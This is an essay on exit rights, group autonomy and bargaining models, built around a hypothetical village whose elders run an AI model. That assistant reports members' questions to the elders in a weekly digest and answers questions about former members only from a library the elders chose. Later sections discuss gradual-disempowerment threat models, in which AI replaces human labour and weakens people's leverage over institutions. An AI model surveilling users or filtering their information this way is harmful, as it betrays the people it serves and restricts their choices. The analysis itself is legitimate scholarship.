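John Locke held that living in a country can amount to tacit agreement to obey its government. In discussing his followers, Sharp lists stricter conditions for valid consent. The person must know that she is consenting, face a clear choice, have adequate information and have an alternative that wouldn't be extremely damaging to her. Sharp argues that residence doesn't meet these conditions because most people have no idea that living somewhere counts as a promise, and emigrating often requires great sacrifice. Some suggest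 that a right to leave still has value because it makes citizenship partly voluntary. Sharp rejects this because consent that isn't voluntary enough is invalid and so can't justify anything.

Kukathas can avoid part of this. He calls Fatima free because she hasn't rejected her life, which is a weaker claim than saying that she has agreed to it. But if the elders rely on this weaker claim, they can say only that Ruth hasn't left, not that she has given them permission.

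Members may also have good reasons for choices that keep them in a bad position. In *Oppression by Choice* (1994), the philosopher Ann Cudd argues, against other writers, that a disadvantage can be oppressive even if women chose it. Suppose employers pay women less than men. When a couple has a baby, they lose less income if the mother stops working, so she does. Employers notice that women often leave their jobs, so they keep paying them less. Everyone has acted sensibly, but the women are still worse off. Something similar could happen in the village, where few girls leave because they don't know chemistry, and the elders see no point in teaching it to them because so few leave.

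Cudd holds that a person is coerced when somebody denies them an alternative they morally ought to have, so not every hard choice is coerced. Cudd and Kukathas could therefore agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about whether she is free, because they disagree about what her community owes her.

A member who is happy to stay because the group raised her to be is a harder case. Baccarini and Perhat use the example of a judge named Meghan, who convicts a defendant after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. Meghan is satisfied with her verdict, but they argue that she has acted on the agency's conscience rather than her own, and they suggest that the same might be true of Fatima.

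This argument needs careful limits, because experience shapes everyone's wishes. Ruth may want to be a nurse because a nurse was kind to her when she was seven. If influence were enough to discredit a preference, outsiders could ignore anything a believer told them about her own life. Cudd similarly objects to theories that explain women's choices entirely by false consciousness, the mistaken belief that their situation is fair or inevitable. She thinks false consciousness explains some choices, but that using it to explain all of them treats women as mere victims and disrespects people who have had to make hard decisions.

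Meghan's case supports a narrower test of whether somebody withheld or distorted evidence to produce the preference. A preacher who tells Ruth that the outside world is wicked passes this test if she can check that claim against other sources. The elders fail it when they let the assistant answer questions about former members only from a library they chose.

### Children

These arguments mostly assume that the person who might leave is an adult. A six-year-old didn't choose her community and can't leave it. In *Minors within Minorities* (2005), the political theorist Rob Reich treats children as the hard case for theories of exit, because a group that controls their schooling also strongly affects whether they will be able to leave when they grow up.

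Timing is the main difficulty. If Ruth gains the right to leave at 18, but the assistant stopped teaching her science at 12, she gets the right after losing much of her ability to use it. Courts have sometimes tolerated this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade.

According to Baccarini and Perhat, Kukathas finds his own conclusion about children troublesome but thinks his theory commits him to it. They reply that parents who end a child's schooling early, or have her body mutilated, protect only their own consciences and ignore the one she will one day have. Genital mutilation is the clearest example, because a woman who leaves at 20 can't undo what her parents arranged when she was eight.

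Barry thinks one needn't be a liberal to want the state to step in here, because any state with a duty to protect people from injury and death would have to. Otherwise, he would leave a good deal to parents, including what their children may watch on television. The reviewer in Policy, though sympathetic to Kukathas, agrees about physical care and says the state should be able to "exit the child" if parents fall below a minimal standard.

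Schooling is a harder case than injury, because every curriculum leaves things out and state schools also teach children what to admire. Kukathas can point to a long history of failed state interventions. The reviewer accepts that history but sees it as a reason for caution, not as proof that a state should never intervene. A cautious state might require only that every child learn to read, do arithmetic, know that other people live differently, and be educated enough to train for ordinary work. The elders could add whatever they liked. An AI tutor would make the requirement cheaper to meet, because a village with no chemistry teacher could still offer chemistry, and the elders would find it harder to claim that they couldn't afford a teacher.

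### Leaving a country

Leaving a country is harder than leaving a church, because a person can leave a church by no longer attending but has to enter another country to leave their own. Rulers have also set financial conditions on leaving. Barry cites the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let German princes choose the religion of their territories and gave subjects who objected a right to emigrate. Those subjects first had to pay off their debts to the prince, which could be impossible.

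Sharp defines the right to emigrate as a moral right to leave a state's territory, with a corresponding duty on the state not to obstruct departure. He bases this right on three grounds because each explains something the others don't.

The most familiar argument for a right to leave is that it protects basic rights. Emigration lets people escape a state that persecutes them or fails to protect them from violence and extreme poverty, and it would be clearly wrong to make them stay. But this argument covers only people in danger. Norway protects its citizens' basic rights, and it would still be wrong for Norway to forbid them to leave.

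Personal freedom also covers the Norwegians, since people have careers, relationships and plans that may take them abroad. Sharp accepts this but argues that it can't be the whole explanation. If Canada justly absorbed the United States and then banned emigration, Canadians could move to Texas or Hawaii without asking anyone, so they might have more places to go than before. Yet the ban would seem wrong in much the same way as a ban on leaving today's Canada. An AI that only counted people's options might mistake the larger, closed country for an improvement.

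Sharp adds an argument from social equality. Officials have power over ordinary citizens, and rich citizens have more influence over officials than poor ones do. Democracy reduces these inequalities but doesn't remove them, since even the best representatives have far more power than the people who elect them. Sharp compares the citizen to a woman with a domineering husband, who can try to make the marriage equal or divorce him. When reform isn't feasible or would demand too much of her, she has a right to leave him, and a citizen likewise has a right to leave the state's jurisdiction. The option to leave is valuable even to people who never use it, because power they could escape threatens their equal standing less.

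Kukathas relies on freedom of association, which is less useful here. Sharp says it may explain why a prisoner can leave the prison's book club, but not why she can leave the prison. The same problem arises wherever a community controls land. Ruth might want to give up the faith but keep her room, and a theory that treats the village as a club doesn't settle whether she may.

The right to leave one's own country is also of little use to someone whom every other country turns away. Sharp argues that the argument from equality therefore extends to immigration, and that other states have duties towards people who need somewhere to go. He accepts that a single state may have good reasons not to admit everyone who wants to come, but this leaves open which country must act when all of them refuse.

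## Philosophical arguments for protection inside the group

Even if the state removed every obstacle to Ruth's departure, so that she had her back wages, her school record and a place at a nursing college, she might still prefer to stay with her parents and her faith. She also asked for a say in the common fund, and even a well-funded right to leave doesn't give her that.

Shachar, in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), calls this kind of choice an ultimatum between a woman's rights and her culture, and argues that two opposing camps both present her with it. Okin would have the state enforce its own law on everybody, so a woman would get her rights but might lose customs she values. Kukathas relies on exit, so a woman can keep the customs only if she gives up the rights. Shachar faults Okin for treating women who stay as victims who can't understand their own situation,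 when many see both good and bad in their culture. She compares Kukathas's view of members who stay to American law for much of the nineteenth century, which held that a battered wife had accepted her husband's abuse if she had married him freely and hadn't left.

Shachar calls the underlying problem the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". A state that wants to treat a minority fairly gives the minority's leaders some of its authority, and the leaders' rules then harm members who were already weak. If a religious community controls divorce, for example, a wife may lose her claim to property, maintenance or her children. The paradox concerns burdens that fall systematically on one kind of member. It is most severe in family law and schooling, which largely determine who belongs to the group in the next generation.

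A government could create the same paradox in Ruth's village by paying for the elders' assistant. The grant would help the community's business but also pay for the digest of members' questions.

### Dividing authority between group and state

Shachar's remedy is "joint governance", which she develops at book length in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). It has three rules.

1. Split each field of law into parts. Family law has at least two, which are status (whether a couple is married) and distribution (who gets the money and the children). Nobody can fully settle a divorce without deciding both.
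2. Give neither side a monopoly. If the group decides status, the state decides distribution, so each needs the other's cooperation.
3. Let members switch at set points. If the group offers a member no remedy within a fixed time, she may take her problem to the state. The state and the group agree on the terms in advance, so she doesn't have to fight an expensive test case.

An Israeli case that Shachar recounts shows how such a split can work. A Muslim woman wanted child support for a daughter born outside marriage. Muslim courts had sole authority over paternity among Muslims, and the court she went to held that the alleged father had no legal tie to the girl. A civil court then said it had no power to hear the case. The Supreme Court let the religious ruling stand but held that the girl must have somewhere to claim support, and it sent that question back to the civil court. The civil court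 could therefore order the man to pay child support even though the religious court had found no legal tie between him and the girl.

### A divorce under divided authority

Shachar illustrates the scheme with divorce under Orthodox Jewish law, which requires the husband to consent to a religious decree called a *get*. No rabbi can force him to consent. If he refuses, his wife can't remarry within the faith, even after a civil divorce, and some husbands demand money or custody in return for their consent.

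A hypothetical couple, Leah and Daniel, have no children and $10,000 in savings. If nobody can divide the savings until the religious divorce is final, Daniel can offer to consent to the divorce if Leah accepts $1,000. She gets nothing by refusing, so she may agree. Under joint governance, the religious authorities still decide whether the couple is married, but the state awards each of them $5,000 after perhaps a year of separation, even if Daniel hasn't consented.

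Daniel could still get more than his half, contrary to what Shachar says, because he controls something Leah wants. If being free to remarry in her faith is worth $3,000 to her, he could demand $3,000 of her share and leave her with $2,000. To prevent this, the state would also have to cancel such bargains. Ontario's Family Law Act of 1986 lets a court set aside a settlement if one spouse made concessions to get a religious barrier to remarriage removed. Even without such a law, Leah would be in a stronger position than before, because she would have $5,000 to live on while she refused his demand.

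Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, objects that if divorce costs men more, fewer of them will agree to it. He is right if property can't be divided until the divorce, since Daniel could then deny Leah her share by never consenting. The objection is much weaker if the year starts at the separation, because refusing would save Daniel nothing.

Daniel might still refuse out of spite. Leah could then use her right to switch and ask the state to end the civil marriage. Shachar admits that this is only a partial solution, because Leah's own community would still treat her as Daniel's wife. The right to switch is mainly meant to pressure the community's leaders, who would lose control over who counts as married unless they found their own way to deal with husbands like Daniel. In *Transformative accommodation*, a chapter of the 2001 book, Shachar describes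 the group and the state as having to "bid" for members' loyalty instead of taking it for granted.

New York gives this theory some support. By the early 1980s, growing numbers of Orthodox women were leaving the community because they couldn't get religious divorces, and some of its most conservative leaders asked the state for help. A 1983 law then required anyone seeking a civil divorce to swear that they had removed any religious barriers to the other spouse's remarriage. So the leaders responded to losing members by getting the state to put pressure on husbands, but the religious rule that gave husbands their power did not change.

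Joint governance also leaves some exclusions in place. In the Santa Clara Pueblo case, according to Spinner-Halev, Shachar would let the tribe keep refusing membership to the daughter of a woman who had married outside the tribe, but would have it offer the daughter educational or other loans. In *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, a review of Shachar's book, Mitnick (2003) calls joint governance path-breaking but thinks it would do little for most of the members at risk.

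Ruth's case suggests one reason why. Joint governance divides powers that the law recognises, such as the power to declare a couple divorced. But the elders' power over Ruth comes mostly from owning the houses, handing out the jobs and running the assistant, and no statute gave them these powers. Groups can also use contracts to get around the division. Shachar's *Privatizing Diversity* discusses requests to let families take disputes out of public courts and into religious ones. If Leah had signed an agreement to do this at her wedding, and the state enforced it, she could lose the protection of the state's half of the scheme.

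Shachar doesn't apply her rules to AI, but they could extend to the village assistant. The elders would choose what it taught about scripture, and an outside body would control its science lessons, school records and wage accounts. If Ruth asked the elders for her school record and they didn't answer within 30 days, she could get it from the outside body without their permission.

### Withdrawing from one practice

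Zucker thinks earlier writers were wrong to treat exit as all or nothing. She describes a range of options, which she calls gradational exit, with leaving the group altogether as the most extreme. A member can also withdraw from one practice, such as an arranged marriage, and otherwise stay. Ruth could keep attending services and eating with her parents but have her wages paid into her own account.

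A member can make a partial exit even if the wider society is unwilling to take her in. This matters in countries such as Israel, where the conflict between Jews and Palestinians makes it hard for a woman from the Arab minority to join the majority. She doesn't have to become a campaigner either. If enough women quietly stop following a custom, it may fade without anyone having to win an argument about it.

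Zucker points out that members of very strict groups already bend the rules. She cites Angela Campbell's study of Bountiful, a fundamentalist Mormon community in British Columbia, where weddings increasingly resemble weddings outside the community. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a young woman there could refuse a husband.

A group can reject a partial exit. The elders may tell Ruth that she must either share her wages or leave. Zucker relies mainly on public services, such as legal aid, welfare payments, family courts and protection from domestic violence. These would help a wife trying to leave a bad marriage, but they wouldn't stop the elders from taking back the house Ruth's parents live in.

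Zucker also argues that the state should pay for these services because states often helped to build the barriers. Most earlier writers treated the state as a bystander that must decide whether to step in. Canada's Indian Act of 1869 took away an Indigenous woman's legal status, and with it her permission to live on reserve land, if she married a man without that status. Parliament repealed the rule in 1985, though some distinctions between the descendants of men and women lasted until 2019. Even after the repeal, many Indigenous governments, which had little money and mostly male leaders, refused to give the women and their descendants back what they had lost.

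In South Africa, colonial courts and officials wrote down a version of customary law that made women permanent minors. A woman couldn't own property, sign a contract or go to court without a male guardian's help. Zucker's Israeli example cites a 2009 paper, which reported that more than 60% of girls in the Bedouin villages of the Negev desert dropped out of high school, and that long distances and bad roads discouraged their parents from sending them. A school bus might help some of these girls more than any ruling about their community's customs.

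This history weakens a government's excuse for doing nothing. A government that helped to block a woman's exit from her community can't cite respect for the community's privacy as a reason not to act. But the argument depends on the facts of each case. It would apply to Ruth if the government had excused the village school from teaching science, but much less if the elders had created all her difficulties.

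Zucker doesn't discuss AI either, but gradational exit suggests that a member should be able to refuse one function of a shared assistant and keep the rest. Ruth could keep her questions out of the elders' digest and still study chemistry with the assistant. Every member's questions would have to stay out of the digest unless that member chose to include them, because if Ruth were the only person to opt out, the elders would learn almost as much from her silence as they did from her questions.

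### A say in the rules

Ruth asked for a vote on the common fund. The political theorists Seyla Benhabib, in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), and Monique Deveaux, in *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States* (2006), defend a democratic approach that takes requests like hers seriously. They argue that because members disagree about what their customs require, the people who live under a custom should debate it and help decide its future. Benhabib's conditions include equal civil and political rights for members of minorities and the freedom to leave. Deveaux puts more weight on bargaining and compromise, and wants people to be able to reopen decisions.

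Zucker, drawing on Deveaux, describes how this worked when South Africa reformed customary marriage in the 1990s. At hearings held by the country's Law Commission, some reformers proposed a single marriage law for everybody, but the proposal didn't win enough support. Most participants also opposed a ban on polygamy, partly because they thought it would fail and leave women in polygamous marriages without protection.

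The 1998 law kept polygamy but gave wives the power to own property and equal rights to custody. Family courts took over divorce from local chiefs, and a man who wanted another wife had to ask a court to approve a contract dividing the family's property. Most participants opposed a ban on polygamy, though an outsider who wanted to help these women might well have started with one.

The main objection is that people who can't leave a group often can't take part in its discussions either. Zucker argues that the same obstacles can keep a woman from doing either. She may be unable to read the proposal, or she may depend for her home on the man she would have to contradict. Zucker also cites Gurpreet Mahajan's account of reform without women's participation among the Parsis, a religious minority in India. Several liberal men made the community's family law fairer to women, which gave the women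 better rules but no power to defend them if less sympathetic men took over.

Okin wanted women consulted in settings where nobody could intimidate them. That would be difficult in a village of 400, where the elders could see from a show of hands who agreed with Ruth. A secret ballot would protect her when she voted, but she would still have to persuade people first. She could also lose a fair vote. If 150 of the 200 adults preferred to keep the present rule, she would have been consulted but would still have no money of her own. So some protections, such as Benhabib's conditions, have to be kept out of the vote.

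Benhabib and Deveaux weren't writing about AI, but their approach would require members to have a say in how a shared assistant works. Ruth and her neighbours could propose books for its library and vote on who reads the digest. The assistant could also circulate a member's argument to every household without revealing who wrote it, which would help her find allies before the elders identified her.

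### Reform imposed on oppressed groups

Most of these remedies give the state a role inside the group. Spinner-Halev questions whether a state should reform a group it has oppressed. He agrees that equality for women is a matter of justice. But he thinks a state also commits an injustice when it forces new rules on people it has mistreated, and that avoiding this injustice is often more important than ending discrimination against women.

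Spinner-Halev calls a group oppressed if its members suffer violations of their basic liberties, severely reduced economic opportunities or considerable discrimination by public and economic institutions. Such a group has good reason to doubt a government that suddenly claims to act in its interest. Forced reform has also done great harm. Western governments took Indigenous children from their parents and banned Indigenous languages, and in the 1950s the United States declared that some tribes no longer existed. He links forced assimilation to despair, unemployment and high suicide rates.

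His main example is the Shah Bano case, which India's Supreme Court decided in 1985. Shah Bano's husband had divorced her after 44 years and claimed that under Muslim law he owed her only three months' support. The court ruled that he had to support her until she remarried. It also offered its own interpretation of the Koran and called for one family law for all Indians. Muslims had recently suffered in riots, and Hindu activists wanted to turn a well-known mosque into a temple, so many Muslims saw the ruling as part of a campaign to absorb them. Large protests followed, and Parliament passed a law reversing the decision.

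Egypt, by contrast, gave women equal rights to divorce in 2000 with little protest. Spinner-Halev attributes the difference to who made the change, since Egypt's legislature was mostly Muslim and some of the clergy agreed. This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because many Egyptian Muslims were already angry about the old rules and had pressed for new ones. Some Indian Muslims, including women's organisations, also supported the ruling, so Parliament satisfied one part of the community at the expense of another.

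Spinner-Halev would let a state intervene, with care, when a group systematically denies its members physical safety or the means to survive. Otherwise, he would have India and Israel stop choosing whose version of Muslim family law counts and let Muslims elect representatives to decide. The state could meanwhile teach every girl to read, train women for work and pay community organisations to support divorced wives.

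Zucker objects that he treats fairness to the group and fairness to its women as a trade-off. She argues that if the state helped cause the unfairness to both, repairing the damage can often help both. This is convincing for roads and legal aid, which a whole community can use, but less so for Shah Bano's case, because the judges had to decide which law governed her husband's duty to support her, and either answer would have wronged somebody.

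This argument would be of little use to Ruth's elders, because nothing in her story suggests that the state has oppressed her community. It would be much more useful to an Indigenous nation. Although Spinner-Halev doesn't mention AI, his view would count against a government that put its own assistant into the homes of people it had long mistreated, even if the assistant gave excellent advice. The group would choose its own system through elected representatives, and the state would insist only that nobody use it to endanger members or cut them off from food and shelter.

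### Parekh's reply to Okin

The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh is cautious about reforming any minority, whether or not a state has oppressed it. In a reply to Okin in Boston Review, he agrees that forced marriage and the suppression of women are evil. He thinks outsiders should demand respect for certain basic rights but "go no further".

Inequality between the sexes is hard to measure once the obvious cruelties are set aside. In some societies women rank below men when they are young and above them when they become grandmothers, so an outsider may not be able to say how unequal the sexes are overall. Women may also see their own position differently from how outsiders see it. Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. He concedes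 that women are often brainwashed. He says outsiders should neither accept a woman's account uncritically nor replace it with their own.

Parekh also warns that a community under constant attack is likely to panic and close ranks, and so become less willing to change. He expects contact with the wider society to create pressure for reform eventually, and he would then give reformers whatever help they need and ask for.

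This advice is sensible where reformers can ask for help, but in Ruth's village the assistant may report the first person who thinks of asking. The elders could then say truthfully that nobody had requested help. The restraint Parekh advises therefore depends on members being able to contact outsiders privately. Parekh doesn't extend his advice to AI, but an AI that followed it would not lecture contented members about equality. It would put Ruth in touch with someone outside the village if she asked, and it would keep her request out of the digest.

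## Bargaining models of when a threat to leave works

Suppose Ruth finds someone outside who helps her argue for a vote on the common fund. The elders may still give her nothing, even if her argument is good. Political scientists have used game theory to work out when leaders give way. They model a complaint as a move in a game in which each side acts on its best guess about what the other will do next.

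Hirschman claimed that easy exit makes a group lose its critics, but also that a credible threat to leave strengthens a complaint. Much of this work tries to reconcile the two claims. Either effect could occur with the three people who could keep the workshop's accounts before the assistant took over. If a firm in town offered them all jobs, they might leave, and the elders would hear no more about the fund. Or they might mention the offer at the next meeting, and the elders might start listening to them.

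### Ruth's complaint as a game

Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* describes a game between a government and a citizen that also fits the elders and Ruth. The elders have already taken something from her, say an allowance of $100 a month. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. Complaining takes effort, and the elders may punish her for it. If she complains, they either restore the allowance or ignore her. If they ignore her, she makes a last choice between leaving and staying.

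The allowance has a value of 1. E is the value to Ruth of leaving rather than staying without the allowance, and c is what she loses by complaining. L is what the elders gain if she stays, which can include her work, her political support or legitimacy.

| How the game ends | Ruth gets | The elders get |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and they give way | 1 − c | L |
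| She complains, they ignore her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, they ignore her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game can be solved by working backward from Ruth's last choice. Once the elders have ignored her, she has lost c whether she stays or leaves, so she leaves only if E is above 0. The elders can predict this. If E is 0 or less, she will stay anyway, and they get 1 + L by ignoring her but only L by giving way, so they ignore her however much they need her. If E is above 0, she will leave if ignored, so they get 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way. They give way only if L is greater than 1, meaning that keeping her is worth more to them than the allowance.

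So the elders yield only when Ruth can credibly threaten to leave and they depend on her. Even then, she will complain only if getting the allowance back, less the burden of complaining, is at least as good for her as leaving.

Suppose leaving is worth $50 a month to her, complaining costs her $20, and keeping her is worth $200 to the elders. She complains, they restore the $100, and she ends up $80 ahead. Then the assistant takes over her bookkeeping, and keeping her is worth only $60. The elders would now rather keep the $100 than keep her, so she leaves without complaining and gains $50. If leaving would instead make her $50 worse off, she stays and says nothing, whether keeping her is worth $200 or $60 to the elders.

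This result is a little too simple because it assumes the elders must restore all of the allowance or none of it. When keeping Ruth is worth $60 to them, they could give back $50, keep the other $50 and keep her too. They would then have $110 in value, compared with $100 if she left. The elders would let her leave only if keeping her was worth less than the $50 needed to hold her. Real leaders can often make partial offers like this.

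Ruth may also do better if the elders can't tell whether she could leave. In the case where keeping her is worth $200, they have $200 if they give way. If they ignore her, they have $300 if she was bluffing and $100 if she wasn't, so giving way is better whenever they think she is more likely than not to go. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that such uncertainty can help weak citizens, who should be careful not to reveal their position. The weekly digest makes that advice hard to follow. If Ruth asked about nursing colleges, and then about what a student does with no diploma and no savings, the elders would know that she wanted to go and that she probably couldn't.

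In a longer version of the game, the leaders first decide whether to take the allowance. If they depend on a member who could leave, they don't take it, and she never needs to complain. Villagers might therefore stay silent because they are powerful, helpless or content, and an outsider who counted complaints couldn't tell which.

The people who win by threatening to leave are not necessarily the ones who deserve to. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments were responsive to industries that relied on highly skilled people but predatory towards the general population. Ruth's brother, who has a driving licence and contacts in town, might get his way over the fund even if Ruth had the better case.

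### The decision to organise

Ruth would probably need many other members to ask for the vote with her. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, adds the decision to organise, which lets him show how both of Hirschman's claims can be true.

Suppose each worker who stays in the village produces $100 a day for himself and the elders to divide. If he left, he would make $20 a day elsewhere, and the elders would make $20 without him. If the workers haven't organised, the elders can offer each of them $20, which is just enough to keep him. If the workers have organised, they bargain with the elders. Each side gets the $20 it could make by parting, and they split the remaining $60 equally, so the worker gets $50, which is $30 more than he would get if the workers hadn't organised.

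If the outside wage rises to $60, a worker gets $60 without organising. If the workers organise, only $20 remains to split, and he gets $70, so organising adds $10. If organising takes time and trouble that each worker values at $20 a day, they organise when the outside wage is $20 but not when it is $60.

A better exit therefore makes organised workers stronger but gives them less reason to organise. They still gain from the better exit, since $60 without organising is more than $50 minus the $20 cost of organising. In Gehlbach's notation, the total is 1, members would get q<sub>C</sub> by leaving, and the leaders would then get q<sub>L</sub>. Members organise only if the cost is below (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)/2.

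AI could raise what the leaders get when somebody leaves. If the assistant did most of the work, so that the elders made $70 a day without the worker, and he could still make only $20 elsewhere, he and the elders would have $10 left to split. Organising would bring him only $5, so he wouldn't bother. Gehlbach suggests something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when workers often quietly accepted long delays in being paid. The worst offenders tended to be employers who dominated the local job market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

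Gehlbach's model also separates two kinds of loyalty. If Ruth can't bear the thought of leaving, the elders can offer her less, so Gehlbach calls this an exit tax. He uses the term voice subsidy for a sense of duty to put the village right, which would make it easier for her to organise. An assistant that taught children never to leave would let the elders offer them less and still keep them.

Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder to organise, but they don't always gain by blocking exit, because people who can't leave have more reason to organise. East Germany's government cracked down on dissent while encouraging some of its loudest opponents to emigrate. Ruth's elders might do the same and offer to pay her bus fare to leave. The digest would help them choose whom to send away and could help them work out the least each remaining household would accept.

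The collapse of the East German government in 1989 shows how hard it is to test these models on a single case. Clark, Golder and Golder emphasise exit. In their account, Hungary opened its border with Austria in May, which gave East Germans a credible way out for the first time since 1961, and a population that had seemed docile began to protest. The government gave way, which revealed that it had depended on its citizens all along.

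In Gehlbach's model, though, a better exit alone should have made people less likely to organise. He thinks the risk of protesting may have fallen even more than the cost of leaving, because the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary. The exodus may also have shown those who stayed that the regime was weak, or that their neighbours were as unhappy as they were. Ruth's neighbours would find it harder to learn such things from people who had left, because the assistant uses the elders' library to answer questions about those people.

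### Warren's case for helping people leave

The political theorist Mark Warren wants governments to spread the power to leave more widely. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), he argues that this power should be as central to democracy as votes are, because it can be an easy and effective protection for people without a voice. He thinks people need the capacity to leave as well as the right. A blog post about his article, *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), gives examples of policies that create what he calls enabled exit, such as full employment or a guaranteed income, which let a worker afford to quit a job she was always legally free to quit.

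Enabled exit would help Ruth a lot, especially if the income went into her own account. But Warren also expects exit to make elites more responsive, and the game between Ruth and the elders suggests that this will happen only if the elders lose something when she leaves. A government could create such a loss by paying the village, say, $2,000 a year for each resident. The elders would then have a reason to treat her better, but also a new reason to stop her from leaving, so the grant would help her only if someone also protected her exit.

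The blog post objects that Warren leaves too much to the state. He says little about leaving the state itself, and the kinds of exit he favours mostly depend on state funding. This is a minor problem for Ruth, whose difficulty is with the elders, but a serious one for a citizen whose own government runs the assistant, because she would be asking that government to pay for her exit.

### Ruth's bargain in numbers

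A made-up example shows how the losses from leaving combine with the value of a member's work. Life outside is worth 10 to Ruth once she has settled. Forfeited wages, rent and lonely months take 3 off that, so leaving is worth 7 to her. To keep her, the elders must make staying worth at least 7.

Suppose her cost of leaving rises to 8 because the assistant has taught her no chemistry and the elders won't release her school record. The elders now need to give her only 2 to keep her, even if the assistant has doubled the village's total wealth, because the least she will accept depends on her alternative and not on how much the elders have.

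The elders will offer her no more to stay than her work is worth to them. Suppose her work is worth 5 to them, and life in the village, including her parents and her faith, is worth 4 to her. Life elsewhere is worth 10 to her, minus whatever she loses by leaving. If she loses 3, leaving gives her 7, so the elders must add 3 to keep her, and they would add as much as 5 if she bargained well. If the assistant does her work, keeping her is worth nothing to them and her threat gets her nothing, but she can still leave and have 7 instead of 4. If she loses 8, leaving gives her only 2, so she stays, and the elders could take away almost 2 before she would leave.

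A guarantee that reduced her losses from leaving would therefore help her even if nobody needed her. If an outside body secured her wages and school record, and so cut those losses from 8 back to 3, she could count on at least 7. But she might have to leave home to get it, and if the elders had no use for her work, she would have no more say over the fund than before.

### Reasons to hold a member whose work nobody needs

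Once the assistant does Ruth's work, the elders in this example lose nothing if she goes, so they have no reason to make leaving hard. This is a good objection to the fear that AI will trap people. Similarly, a factory that has automated its night shift has no reason to stop its night workers from quitting. A village that no longer needed its critics might even expel them, in which case Ruth would need a right to stay more than a right to leave.

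If the elders still try to keep her, they must want something other than her labour. They may believe that leaving will damn her. Her parents may fear for the family's honour. The community may need members, because a village of 400 that loses its young women will struggle to raise another generation. Or the elders may fear what she would tell outsiders about the fund.

In each of these cases somebody in the village loses something when she leaves, but that dependence may be less useful to her than the village's need for a bookkeeper was. An unhappy bookkeeper can work slowly or make mistakes, so the elders had a reason to keep her fairly content. Now they may need only her presence to keep up the village's numbers, or her silence to protect its secrets. They will probably obstruct her departure if that is easier than making her happy.

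The elders' desire for secrecy lets Ruth offer to keep quiet in return for her wages, but it also gives them a motive to frighten her. If they think her soul is at stake, they are unlikely to let her go whatever she offers, and AI does not reduce that concern.

### The dependence argument applied to whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about entire societies. People steer governments and economies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence just because they are needed, as rulers have needed soldiers and skilled workers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a totalitarian state needs security forces staffed by people who might refuse an order. Firms need workers, who can strike, and customers with money to spend.

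If AI takes over these roles, people could keep their votes while their leaders lost much of the incentive to care how people voted. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might grow richer at the same time, as Ruth's neighbours have. They expect the decline to begin before AI can do the work, because people won't want to invest in skills that it will soon replace. For example, the elders might stop training bookkeepers a year before the assistant could keep the books.

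The same argument applies to a group's need for members as well as its need for labour. A harmful ideology has always needed enough followers to sustain it, which limited how much it could harm them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day spread and maintain such an ideology themselves. A sect whose AI assistant preached and taught might worry less about losing members, although it would still need parents if it wanted children to raise in the faith.

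Their clearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and so can ignore its citizens. Clark, Golder and Golder reach much the same conclusion from their game, but they think oil mainly prevents democracy from emerging and doesn't necessarily destroy it where it already exists. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States all had established democratic institutions before they had oil income. This is encouraging, but Ruth's village has no such institutions. The four countries also still needed their people as workers, officials and soldiers, so their experience doesn't show that the same institutions would survive if AI filled those roles.

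A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labour they don't need, but argues that not everyone would lose power as long as AI systems do what their owners want. People would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. More likely, a small number of owners, executives and officials would end up with most of the power.

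That may be a good answer to the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but it does little to help dissenting members, who are rarely among the owners. In Ruth's village, the common fund owns everything and the elders control the fund. The reply's suggestion that each person could have an AI representing their own political interests is more useful to her. The reply also proposes dealing with the problem as it emerges, on the grounds that gradual change leaves time to understand it and respond.

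Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives another reason to expect a response. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people argue about what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often in anticipation of events. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social break.

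This is plausible for a country with unions, newspapers and a history of protest, but less plausible for a village where the elders can read a digest of everyone's questions. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can resist a new technology, but they don't show that people usually do so in time.

Resistance works best while leaders still need the people who resist. Clark, Golder and Golder explain why leaders in that position sometimes accept lasting limits on their power. People who expect their leaders to need them less in future won't trust a promise of good treatment alone, and they may withhold their money or work until they get a firmer guarantee.

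The three bookkeepers could have refused to hand over the ledgers until the elders agreed to a vote on the fund. One refusing alone would have achieved little, since the other two could have handed them over. Once the assistant had the accounts, the elders would have had little to lose by going back on the agreement, so the bookkeepers would also have needed someone outside the village who could enforce it.

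## Formal and simulated tests of AI that protects each person's options

The assistant itself might help hold the elders to an agreement. If its designers built it to protect every member's options, it would have a reason to refuse when the elders asked it to narrow one member's. Some researchers have worked out mathematically what such an AI should aim for, and others have tested simpler aims in simulations.

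*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal. Its formula starts with one person's chance of reaching one goal and builds up to the power of a whole population over time.

### From one goal to a whole village

In this scheme, a goal is any state of the world that a person might want, such as Ruth being a nurse or running the workshop. The AI doesn't know which goal she has. For each possible goal, it estimates the chance that she would reach it if she tried, given how other people and the AI itself are likely to behave. Goals that take longer count for less. With a discount of 1% a month, a nursing qualification that Ruth was certain to get in three years would count as a 70% chance.

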